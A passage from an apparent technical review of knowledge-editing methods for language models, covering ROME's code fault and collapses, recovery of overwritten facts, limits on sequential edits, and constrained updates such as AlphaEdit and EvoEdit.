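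Nearly all the fatal edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had something in common: the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the trouble to ROME's code. ROME's formula uses only k*, the key averaged over random opening texts, but the published code used the key of the bare prompt, k°, in some places:

Δ = (v* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk°).

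If the two keys are similar, this makes little difference. If they barely overlap, the denominator is close to zero and the update becomes very large. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with C as the identity, k* was (1, 0). If the bare prompt instead gives k° = (0.02, 1), the code divides by 0.02 where the formula would divide by 1. The unrelated key (0.6, 0.8), which should have received 60% of the edit, gets a shift about 30 times the size of the edit.

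A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), found this pattern in real collapses. The denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused GPT-2 XL to collapse and 9.60 for normal edits. The paper also explains why one-word subjects trigger collapse. The first token of a text has no earlier tokens to attend to, and in these models its internal representation is very different from those of later tokens. Putting random text before a one-word subject means it no longer comes first, and its key changes completely. ZsRE edits to GPT-J caused no collapses, probably because ZsRE prompts are questions and seldom start with the subject.

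Llama-2 and other newer models avoid collapse in most of these cases because their software adds a special marker at the start of every text. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3 also collapsed.

Using the averaged key throughout fixes the problem. With this change, the highest perplexity among the edits that had previously broken GPT-2 XL was 70.7, compared with 68.8 for the unedited model. Gupta and colleagues tested the corrected version, r-ROME, on 5,000 single edits to GPT-J. Locality rose from 75.8 to 80.6 and generalization from 96.3 to 99.1. On GPT-2 XL, the scores barely changed.

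The corrected method prevents the sudden collapses, and two groups independently reached the same diagnosis of their cause. But on the edits that had previously caused collapse, it wrote the new fact in only 5% of cases in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama-2. The model now stores the fact under the averaged key, but a prompt that starts with the subject still produces the key for the subject with no text before it. Putting random text in front of the test prompt raised success to between 91% and 100%, but users can't be expected to do this, and paraphrases still worked in only 17% to 33% of cases.

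In the 21 Llama-2-7B cases, the subjects end in a period, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr." The correction prevents the collapse in these cases, but Yang and colleagues did not establish why these subjects' keys differ. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the correction does not stop the gradual damage from many edits.

These collapses are damage to the weights and have little to do with the content of the edit. They are rare enough that they barely affect an average over single edits. They matter far more in sequential editing, because one collapse ruins the model for every later edit. CounterFact contains 85 records that cause a collapse in GPT-J, so a random sequence of edits would hit one about every 260 edits. Results for sequential ROME therefore depend heavily on which version of the code the researchers used.

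### The old fact survives the edit

If ROME and MEMIT only override the old fact, it should still be somewhere in the weights. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether that fact can be recovered. They trained a binary mask that sets some weights in the edited matrix to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. They trained it to make the old answer more probable than the new one while removing few weights and keeping the model's other predictions close to the original.

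They trained one mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits to the same model, so it could not adapt to any particular fact. They then tested it on 1,700 other edits. For MEMIT, they trained and tested on batches of 1,000 edits. The table gives their results on the held-out edits.

| | Weights removed from the masked matrix | Old answer beats the new one | Top prediction matches the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
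| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Without the mask, the models gave the old answer in at most 7% of cases. The test edits used the same ten relations as the training edits, so the mask could have learned the right kind of answer for each relation. On ten new relations, it still recovered 77% of the old facts in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama-3.2. The drop for Llama suggests that some of the mask's success depended on familiar relations, but most of it did not. The mask also repaired collapsed models, in one case lowering perplexity from over 21 million to 55.

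Holmov and colleagues think an edit works by writing an unusually strong signal at the subject, which later attention layers pick up so heavily that the old fact never reaches the output. To check this, they measured how much each layer contributed to the model's prediction. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed about 35 times more to the new answer than it had to the old one before the edit. Attention in later layers then added a further surge, while the later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. In Llama-3.2, the surge came later, around layers 19 to 21. The mask removed the surge in both models.

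They also ran ROME with the mask already in place, and its success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Most edits do seem to rely on this mechanism, but their conclusion that edits need it is too strong, since more than a third worked without the masked weights.

The evidence for "excess attention" is indirect. The measured contribution of attention layers to the new answer increases, but this could be because the model attends more to the subject or because it attends as much as before and copies a stronger signal. In either case, a strong signal at the subject's name would explain much of what a single edit does. A mention of the Louvre would shift an unrelated answer toward Rome, and the old answer would return when a question avoids the name. The model would also fail to apply the edit's consequences, since its other knowledge still reflects the old fact.

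The analysis covers only ROME and MEMIT, so other editing methods may work differently. But editing a model with either of these two is a poor way to delete information. If a developer uses ROME to replace a private address with a false one, the real address stays in the model. Someone with access to the weights could make practice edits to a copy of the original model, train a mask on them, and have a good chance of recovering the address.

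## How many edits can a model take before its general abilities fail?

The number of edits a model can take depends mainly on the editing method and on whether the edits are made one at a time or together. Sequential editing with ROME ruins most models within tens or hundreds of edits. With MEMIT, models last for about 100 to 2,000 sequential edits. Several newer editors keep scores on general tests roughly level for thousands of edits, and some for 10,000 or more, but the model's answers about many other facts can still change.

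### The first warnings

Until early 2024, researchers judged edits almost entirely by testing the edited facts and closely related ones. Two groups then independently tested edited models on unrelated tasks. Both results are early and come from models that are now old.

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editors to GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 and tested the edited models on eight tasks, including arithmetic, question answering, summarization and sentiment classification. The edits came from ZsRE, so none were false or harmful. One editor, KN, changes individual neurons that seem linked to a fact, and a single KN edit brought scores on all eight tasks close to zero. With ROME, scores fluctuated and drifted downward as edits accumulated. With MEND and MEMIT, larger batches did more damage in most cases.

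In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) wrote CounterFact facts into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one at a time and tested the models on four language tasks about every ten edits. With ROME, they saw two phases. During gradual forgetting, new edits still succeeded, but the model slowly lost earlier edits, neighboring facts and some of its skill at the tasks. Then a single edit, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th depending on the sequence, caused catastrophic forgetting. The model lost almost all its earlier edits and failed all four tasks, and new edits soon stopped working.

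When Gupta and colleagues applied the edit that triggered the collapse as the first edit to a fresh model, it did the same damage. It moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. This is consistent with the fault in ROME's published code, which causes single edits to break the model often enough to produce collapses in roughly the range they observed. The sudden phase under ROME is therefore probably weak evidence of how many facts a matrix can hold.

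MEMIT's collapse needs a different explanation, because the damage must have built up over the sequence of edits. MEMIT broke GPT-J after about 1,400 edits, made one fact at a time, but the edit just before the collapse was harmless when applied to the unedited model. GPT-J's task scores held up until the collapse, while GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before it collapsed.

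### From 20 edits to 10,000

Li and colleagues used stronger models and harder tests. They made CounterFact edits one at a time and tested the models on MMLU, arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), commonsense questions and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH). The table shows MMLU accuracy in percent for the base versions of two 7-billion-parameter models. PMET is a later method related to MEMIT.

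| Number of edits | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama-2 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 44.2 | 27.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| MEMIT, Llama-2 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0 | 0 |
| PMET, Llama-2 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| ROME, Mistral | 62.3 | 62.3 | 61.5 | 38.6 | 0 | – | – |
| MEMIT, Mistral | 62.3 | 62.6 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 24.6 | 0 | 0 |
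| PMET, Mistral | 62.3 | 62.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A score of zero means the model no longer produces a usable answer.

Li and colleagues concluded that most methods are safe only for a few dozen edits. That describes ROME well but is too strict for MEMIT, which made 50 edits to both models and 100 to Llama-2 with a small loss. The effect of PMET depended heavily on the model. Llama-2 hardly changed after 1,000 edits, but Mistral was useless after 20. KN was again the worst method, reducing Llama-2's scores to zero within ten edits.

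Their figures don't really support their conclusion that editing affects all abilities to about the same extent. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2's arithmetic score had fallen by almost a third, from 14.4 to 9.9, while its MMLU score was down less than two points. After ten PMET edits, Mistral's commonsense score had dropped from 69.5 to 37.9 but its MMLU score had barely changed, so a developer tracking only MMLU would have missed the sign of trouble. After ten more edits, the model's general abilities had failed.

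One example is a word problem about a program's downloads over three months. Unedited Llama-2 correctly answers 366. After 50 ROME edits, it still writes fluent English but wrongly answers 9. After 100 edits, it no longer gives meaningful answers.

Li and colleagues made 10,000 sequential edits to Llama, Mistral and GPT-2 XL with ROME, MEMIT and PMET. The edited models answered every input with an empty string or random characters, which they call the "muting effect". GPT-J did far better after 10,000 edits in the original MEMIT experiments, but those experiments made all the edits in one batch.

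### Do size and instruction tuning help?

Li and colleagues report that editing causes fewer side effects in larger models. They tested Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained in the same way. The table gives scores in percent before editing and after ten ROME edits.

| Pythia model | MMLU, unedited | MMLU, 10 edits | BBH, unedited | BBH, 10 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
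| 160M | 24.4 | 0 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 410M | 26.1 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 1B | 25.5 | 25.5 | 25.4 | 0.5 |
| 2.8B | 28.0 | 22.7 | 28.7 | 0.0 |
| 6.9B | 25.7 | 1.9 | 27.6 | 0 |
| 12B | 26.2 | 2.6 | 28.7 | 0 |

The mid-sized models did best on MMLU, and every model failed on BBH. The unedited models were close to guessing on MMLU, so they had little ability to lose on that test. MEMIT caused almost no change at any size up to 100 edits, the largest number tested. Its scores for the 2.8B and 6.9B models are identical to four decimal places on every test, so one set is probably a copying error. None of this is good evidence that larger models withstand editing better. Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, took 20 ROME edits with little loss, while a Pythia model of about the same size failed within ten.

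The evidence on whether instruction tuning helps models withstand edits is mixed. After 50 ROME edits, the instruction-tuned Mistral had lost about 12 points on MMLU, compared with 24 for the base model. After 100 MEMIT edits, the chat version of Llama-2 dropped only from 20.3 to 18.5 on arithmetic, while the base version lost much more. But 100 MEMIT edits reduced the instruction-tuned Mistral's MMLU score to zero, while the base model still scored 24.6.

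The ROME results for Llama-2's chat version also look suspicious. One edit appears to lower its arithmetic score from 20.3 to 15.3, which is exactly the base model's score after one edit. Most of the later scores also nearly match the base model's, so someone may have tested the wrong model. At best, instruction tuning seems to delay the collapse by tens of edits.

### Why earlier results looked better

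Editing papers had reported success rates close to 100%, partly because researchers usually undid each edit before making the next. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the way researchers score each edit also contributed to these high rates.

Suppose an edit should make the model name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics. The usual test uses teacher forcing. It checks the model's first token, then adds the correct first token to the prompt, whatever the model predicted, and checks the second. It repeats this until the end of the correct answer. The test therefore misses later errors that a wrong early token would cause, as well as errors the model would make by continuing past the correct answer. In free generation, the model continues from its own output until it ends the answer itself, and another language model judges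 the result.

Yang and colleagues built the QAEdit dataset from 19,249 questions in three standard question-answering collections. They used six editing methods to correct three models' wrong answers to these questions. With one edit at a time, the average success rate was 95.6% in the usual test and 38.9% in free generation. The rate also fell on the older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions explain little of the gap. The table gives percentage success rates for Llama-3-8B on QAEdit. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and ROME here is the corrected version, r-ROME.

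| | One edit, usual test | One edit, free generation | 1,000 edits, usual test | 1,000 edits, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 0 | 0 |
| FT-M | 100 | 56.0 | 92.5 | 22.9 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 52.6 | 7.2 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 36.8 | 2.2 |

Supplying the correct tokens accounts for only part of the difference. When Yang and colleagues stopped supplying them but still cut the output at the correct length, ROME's score fell from 98.5% to 96.7% on bare questions and from 93.0% to 85.1% when the prompt included task instructions. Letting the model end its own output had a much larger effect, lowering ROME's score from 95.4% to 47.8% on bare questions and from 78.3% to 55.6% with instructions.

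Many of the failed answers begin correctly. One model repeated Röntgen's name over and over, and another wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. These are bad answers, but they don't show that the edit failed to store the fact. An unedited model without chat training may also ramble after a short answer. The 38.9% is therefore a fair measure of how useful the edited answers are, but it probably underestimates how many facts the editors stored.

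ROME and MEMIT collapse after 1,000 edits, scoring close to zero even in the usual test, which uses teacher forcing. Correcting ROME's code did not prevent its collapse. FT-M is more worrying because its edit success was still high, at 92.5%, while its locality score was down to 12.7% in the usual test and 0.4% in free generation. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) found that edit success stayed perfect while general abilities disappeared in three of five combinations of model and method after 1,000 edits with published settings.

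The same experiments cast doubt on two of Li and colleagues' results. In their tables, MEND leaves Llama-2 undamaged after 1,000 edits, while GRACE reduces its scores to zero by 100 edits. Yang and colleagues found nearly the reverse on the chat version of Llama-2. After 1,000 edits, MEND scored zero on both edit success and locality, while GRACE had perfect locality. Gupta and colleagues had also seen MEND ruin GPT-J abruptly. GRACE leaves the original weights alone, so a total collapse would be surprising. Li's and Yang's groups both used the same software package, EasyEdit, and I think a set-up error is more likely than a real difference between the models.

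### Editors that last for thousands of edits

MEMIT's limit depends heavily on how many edits are made at once. Yang and colleagues got its best results by writing all 1,000 facts in one batch, and the results worsened sharply as they made the batches smaller. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared batch editing with editing one fact at a time, over 10,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits, but editing one fact at a time broke the model after about 2,000, both with MEMIT and with AlphaEdit, which restricts each update to directions that ordinary keys hardly use.

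Real updates arrive over time, so Liu and colleagues derived a sequential version of MEMIT. At every step, it is designed to produce the same weights as applying all the edits so far in one batch. On Qwen3-8B, it had the following scores, in percent.

| CounterFact edits | Edit success | MMLU | Sentiment classification | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 72.5 | 83.0 | 11.3 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 84.0 | 9.9 |
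| 10,000 | 91.3 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 8.8 |

The MMLU score falls by two points between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, which is much milder than the muting effect. The locality scores are very low throughout, but it is hard to tell how much of that the edits caused without a score for the unedited model.

Estimates of how many edits a model can take with AlphaEdit differ. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) used the official code to make edits in batches of 100. They confirmed the original claim that general abilities stay stable up to 3,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1, with most of the decline after 5,000 edits. AlphaEdit failed to write the facts into Gemma-2 and Phi-3.

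After 5,000 edits, all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested were at chance on CounterFact, yet after 10,000 GPT-J was back at 97.8%. This is odd, because a model that had really lost its first 5,000 edits should not recover them after 5,000 more. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artifact. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, even though the probability-based scores matched those in the original paper. They couldn't determine whether AlphaEdit or a fault in the code caused the incoherence.

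*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) reports a much earlier decline for AlphaEdit, also with batches of 100. Its ability score averages five tests, including MMLU and arithmetic. The table shows results in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 CounterFact edits. UltraEdit is a newer weight editor designed for long sequences of edits, while LocFT-BF and KLOD fine-tune one matrix.

| | General abilities | Edit success | Locality |
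|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.1 | 0.9 | 100 |
| ROME | 17.5 | 15.4 | 1.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 25.5 | 80.3 | 15.8 |
| UltraEdit | 60.8 | 35.9 | 6.4 |
| LocFT-BF | 41.9 | 99.8 | 1.9 |
| KLOD | 60.8 | 99.7 | 44.8 |

UltraEdit and KLOD nearly preserved the model's general abilities, but UltraEdit inserted only about a third of the new facts. It also changed most of the answers to unrelated prompts. KLOD changed fewer, but still more than half. The locality measure here counts matching tokens, which is stricter than CounterFact's original rule. A model can evidently keep its reading, arithmetic and exam scores while many of its individual facts change, so a stable MMLU score isn't evidence that an edit was local.

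The kind of edit matters too. After 3,000 ZsRE edits with LocFT-BF, the same model scored 62.1 on general abilities, no lower than before editing, and 51.2 on locality. Jeong and colleagues tested up to 150,000 ZsRE edits. At that point, KLOD still had about 90% edit success and 60% locality, and its general abilities stayed close to LocFT-BF's, while UltraEdit's fell substantially. But KLOD and LocFT-BF train on all the edits together over many passes, so these results may not hold for a developer who has to add facts every week.

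Several other editors from 2026 also report long runs:

- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, substantially preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits.
- *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) covers 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, with tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Its editor held up better than AlphaEdit, which did well early and then dropped.
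- *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that a model kept over 96% of its average score on six tasks after 5,000 sequential edits. It changes a separate table of embeddings for short word sequences, so it needs a model that has one.

In each case the developers of a method tested it themselves, and mostly on short facts from the usual datasets.

For such facts, the estimate of "a few dozen edits" is still about right for ROME but too high for KN. It is now too low for MEMIT, which usually manages a hundred or more edits in sequence and thousands in one batch, and for AlphaEdit on the Llama and GPT models it was built for. The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT and the best fine-tuning methods exceed the estimate by a factor of a hundred or more. Ren and colleagues still found that performance eventually declined with every editor they tried on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though the decline began at different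 points.

General abilities again fail after few edits when the edits are passages of text instead of triples. *ManiEdit* (2026) tests such edits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measures the model's accuracy on three language tasks. With two existing editors, AnyEdit and RECT, accuracy was close to zero after 100 edits. With a third, MOSE, the model had lost much of its accuracy by 200 edits and nearly all of it by 500. However, *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), which introduced MOSE, reports that the method preserves Llama-3-8B's abilities over long sequences of CounterFact edits. With ManiEdit's own method, accuracy was still near the original scores at 500 edits, where the test ended.

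## Why does the damage build up, and do constrained updates prevent it?

Damage builds up mainly because each edit slightly changes the model's outputs for other inputs, and the usual sequential procedure starts the next edit from those changed outputs without correcting them. Limiting the size of each update delays the model's collapse by a few hundred edits. AlphaEdit delays it by thousands by restricting updates to directions that have little effect on a sample of the model's existing knowledge, but this protects that knowledge only approximately. A newer update rule produces the same weights as making all the edits in a single batch, and models edited with it keep most of their measured abilities through 10,000 edits.

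### Small shifts add up

An edit made with ROME's formula shifts the output for every key that overlaps with the subject's key. Each shift is usually small, but it remains when the next edit adds another. Suppose each edit moves some unrelated output by 1% of the size of an edit. After 10,000 edits, the shifts add up to about one full edit (√10,000 × 1%) if their directions are random, because they partly cancel, and to 100 full edits if they all point the same way. The real total is probably between the two.

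A later edit can partly overwrite an earlier one, because the formulas of ROME and MEMIT protect keys from ordinary text but do not include the keys of previous edits. Editing several layers adds another problem because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a change in a lower layer alters the keys in the layers above it. The model may then look up a fact at layer 8 with a slightly different key from the one the editor used to store it.

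### The edited matrices grow

As updates accumulate, the edited matrices also tend to get larger. Liu and colleagues measure a matrix's size by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and prove upper limits on its growth for three kinds of update rule. The first, sequential MEMIT, ignores earlier edits. The second, used by AlphaEdit and many newer editors, includes the keys of earlier edits in the formula, which makes successive updates smaller. The third, a batch-equivalent rule that Liu and colleagues derived, always gives the same weights as a single batch edit.

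A one-dimensional example from their proof shows the difference. The matrix is a single number, every key equals 1, and every edit's target output is 1 higher than the original model's. Since all the edits have the same target, the matrix should end up about 1 higher.

| Update rule | Limit on growth after t edits | Growth in the example, 100 edits | Growth in the example, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
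| Ignores earlier edits | proportional to t | 50 | 5,000 |
| Protects the keys of earlier edits | proportional to 1 + log t | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Batch-equivalent | constant | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two rules overshoot because they keep adding a correction that earlier edits have already made. This is a worst case, and much of the growth should cancel in practice because real edits push in different directions and editors usually measure the remaining gap on the current model.

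In experiments, the three kinds of rule still ranked in the same order. With a version of MEMIT that protects earlier keys, the norm shot up at around 6,000 edits, just as edit success and sentiment classification accuracy fell sharply. The timing doesn't show that growth caused the collapse, because the damage may also have caused growth. The proofs assume that keys and corrections stay below a fixed size, but Liu and colleagues note that both can grow along with the weights. Once the outputs are distorted, each edit may need a larger correction, which distorts them further.

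Even with the batch-equivalent rule, the norm can still grow, because the proof only gives it an upper bound. In Qwen3-8B, the norm at layer 4 rose 25%, from 170 after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 212 after 10,000. In the other four edited layers, it rose 4% to 12%. Growth at layer 4 slowed from 7 to 3 per thousand edits, as expected with an upper bound.

### Weak directions in the hidden states

Ren and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's internal representations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a feed-forward layer outputs 4,096 numbers for each token. Across many texts, these outputs vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Ren and colleagues recorded the outputs for n = 100,000 texts and used singular value decomposition to find 4,096 perpendicular directions, ranked by this variation. The singular value σₖ measures the variation along direction k, and the typical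 size of the model's own signal there is σₖ/√n.

If an edit changes the output by cₖ along direction k, the change relative to that signal is

Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ.

A change of a given size is therefore larger relative to the natural signal where σₖ is small. At layer 30, the natural signal is about 15.6 in the strongest direction and 0.00000012 in the weakest. A change of 0.1 is less than 1% of the signal in the strongest direction and about 820,000 times the signal in the weakest. The table gives measured values for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after a single AlphaEdit edit.

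| Layer | Largest σ | Smallest σ | Directions where R exceeds 1 | Largest R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 194 | 0.0000034 | 4,095 of 4,096 | 1,380,000 |
| 15 | 505 | 0.00012 | 4,095 of 4,096 | 81,100 |
| 25 | 619 | 0.0000095 | 4,093 of 4,096 | 1,400,000 |
| 30 | 4,922 | 0.0000385 | 4,095 of 4,096 | 886,000 |

Ren and colleagues argue that such distortions change how the representations relate to one another, which can disrupt the layers above. Repeated edits make this worse. If their changes are all in the same direction, R grows in proportion to the number of edits, and in practice the directions also move. Ren and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis that experiments could refute.

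One objection is that a large relative change in an unused direction may not matter. Later layers respond to the absolute size of a change, because they rescale the hidden state as a whole and don't amplify each weak direction to match the strong ones. A change of 0.1 where the model had almost no signal therefore does harm only if a later layer is sensitive to that direction. Ren and colleagues accept this point and say they do not assume the weak directions carry meaning.

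The distortion measured after one edit also doesn't predict how many edits a model can take before it collapses. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all push R above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions at layers 5 to 30, but a model lasts for far more edits with AlphaEdit than with ROME. MEND, measured only in the last three layers, pushes R above 1 in at most 14 of the 4,096 directions. Yet sequential editing with MEND caused collapse so quickly that Ren and colleagues had to leave it out of their next analysis.

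That analysis compares R with editing performance at successive points in a sequence of edits. The table gives rank correlations, where −1 means performance always falls as distortion rises.

| | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −0.86 | −0.86 | −0.91 | −0.86 |
| MEMIT | −0.96 | −0.42 | −0.73 | −0.81 |
| WISE | −0.77 | −0.08 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

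The correlations are strong for ROME and mostly strong for MEMIT, but they are weak evidence of a cause. The reported p-values imply only nine points per sequence. Distortion grows and performance falls as edits accumulate, so anything else that grows with the number of edits would also correlate with falling performance. AlphaEdit is more informative because its distortion also grows over the sequence, yet none of its four correlations is statistically significant, and three are positive. Ren and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's constraint keeps its changes away from existing knowledge, which would mean that the location of a change matters more than its relative size.

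Some of the measurements look wrong as well. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute different updates, but the average change in the outputs is the same for all three, to two decimal places, at layers 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The directions also seem to break, recover and break again, which should not happen if damage is accumulating. On a scale where 1 means unchanged, the 2,000 strongest directions at layer 30 scored 0.003 after one AlphaEdit edit, 0.940 after two and 0.002 after four.

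Both patterns would make sense if some of the recordings before and after editing came from different texts. Outputs for two unrelated texts differ by about as much as the natural signal in nearly every direction, which would put most values of R slightly above 1. At layer 15, the average R after an AlphaEdit edit is indeed about 1.1, excluding the largest value. The published figures can't confirm this explanation, but they make the 99.9% hard to rely on.

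Changes in the strongest directions seem to match the collapse more closely. With ROME, the ten strongest directions at layer 30 scored 0.971 after ten edits, 0.274 after 20 and 0.029 after 50. Li and colleagues saw two models of similar size fail over roughly the same range of edits. With AlphaEdit, the ten strongest directions still scored 0.973 after 1,000 edits. These figures fit a simpler explanation than the weak-direction theory: a model fails when edits disturb the directions that carry most of its signal.

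### Limiting the size of each update

If the problem is that matrices change too much, one remedy is to make each update smaller. RECT, proposed by Gu and colleagues, sets the smallest entries of an update to zero. PRUNE limits the edited matrix's condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that the matrix can stretch a vector, to keep small disturbances from becoming large.

Liu and colleagues tested RECT, PRUNE and two similar methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a version of AlphaEdit that doesn't account for earlier edits. All four delayed the collapse, but only by a few hundred edits. Stronger settings preserved unrelated facts better but wrote new facts less reliably. The four methods also added little to the standard version of AlphaEdit, which protects the keys of earlier edits.

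Constrained updates limit each step but not the total change. If an editor halves the size of every step, the weights can still move as far in twice as many steps. Accordingly, the limit on growth in Liu and colleagues' proof has the same growth rate as the underlying editor. Consistent with this, a reasoning model in Ren and colleagues' benchmark had lost nearly all its accuracy in mathematics after 100 edits with RECT.

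### AlphaEdit's constraint

AlphaEdit restricts the directions an update responds to. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are keys from sampled knowledge, usually 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. If these keys leave some directions unused, an update that responds only to those directions cannot change the output for any sampled key. The unused directions form what mathematicians call a null space. AlphaEdit estimates it by decomposing K₀K₀ᵀ and keeping the directions in which the sampled keys have almost no strength. (These are directions among the keys that enter the edited matrix, while Ren and colleagues' weak directions are among its outputs.)

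A matrix P then projects keys onto the unused directions and removes everything else. The update is

Δ = RKᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + βI)⁻¹.

Here, K contains the keys of the new edits, R the gaps between their desired and current outputs, and Kₚ the keys of earlier edits. The term βI keeps the inverse stable and limits the size of the update. This formula omits MEMIT's term for ordinary text because P serves the same purpose.

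The guarantee takes one line of algebra, which Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, set out. The update always has the form DP for some matrix D. If PK₀ = 0, then

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀ + DPK₀ = WK₀.

Every sampled key then gives exactly the same output as before, and this remains true however many such updates follow.

#### Where the guarantee leaks

In practice, a sample of 100,000 keys uses every direction at least a little, so there is no exact null space and PK₀ isn't exactly zero. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains that AlphaEdit instead treats a direction as unused when its singular value falls below a threshold such as 0.01. Each update therefore leaks slightly into the sampled knowledge. Sugawara and Okada's bound shows that the leak is at most the size of D times the size of PK₀, so larger updates can leak more. They credit an earlier paper, *BetaEdit* (2026),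 with measuring this leak and how it builds up over sequential edits.

AlphaEdit's guarantee also applies only to the kinds of text in its sample. In the earlier two-dimensional example, an exact projection would reduce the common key's shift from 8% of the edit to zero but raise the rare key's shift from 119% to 125%. Like ROME's correction, AlphaEdit protects the kinds of text in its sample by moving side effects to other kinds of text, which may include harmful requests in a chat.

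An update can meet the constraint and still damage knowledge close to the edits. Sugawara and Okada used AlphaEdit to make 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL. Only about 0.0003% of the update lay outside the permitted directions, the smallest share they could measure. The edited model scored 64.4% on neighboring facts, compared with the 78.1% that Meng and colleagues found for the unedited model. If both scores follow CounterFact's original scoring rule, the edits lowered the score by about 14 points.

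#### Edits that compete for the same space

AlphaEdit computes P once, before the first edit, so P doesn't protect the edits themselves. All new facts must share the directions that the sample left free. The term with Kₚ penalizes disturbing earlier edits, but doesn't rule it out. Lyu and colleagues found that the size of PKₚ, which measures how much of this free space earlier edits occupy, grew steadily over 10,000 edits. They conclude that AlphaEdit faces an increasingly hard trade-off between writing new facts and keeping old edits. This would help explain why Suresh and Hariharan saw AlphaEdit decline after several thousand edits.

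Lyu and colleagues' own editor, EvoEdit, shrinks the free space after every edit. It finds the part of the new keys that lies in the free directions, represents it by a matrix Q, and removes it from the projector:

Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ − QQᵀ.

Without thresholds or rounding, later edits would then leave the sampled knowledge and all earlier edits unchanged. Lyu and colleagues prove a bound on the error when a threshold is used. They report that EvoEdit matches the best existing editors at around 2,000 edits, retains knowledge better at up to 10,000, and runs up to 3.5 times as fast.

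In the same comparison, PKₚ was several orders of magnitude smaller for EvoEdit than for AlphaEdit. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because EvoEdit removes earlier keys from P, which makes PKₚ close to zero by design, while AlphaEdit's PKₚ grows partly because Kₚ gains columns with every edit. The free directions are also limited. In Llama-3-8B, a key has 14,336 dimensions, and ordinary text already uses many of them. Ten thousand edits with very different keys could use up much of the rest, leaving few for later edits.

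#### Merging constrained updates

A merged update may violate a constraint that each individual update meets. Sugawara and Okada consider hospitals or financial firms that want to correct a shared model without showing one another their edits. Each makes its own AlphaEdit update, and a server merges them. They first tried the merging rule from an existing method, CollabEdit, whose weights suit MEMIT's formula. Every individual update met the constraint almost perfectly, yet up to 14% of the merged update lay outside the permitted directions.

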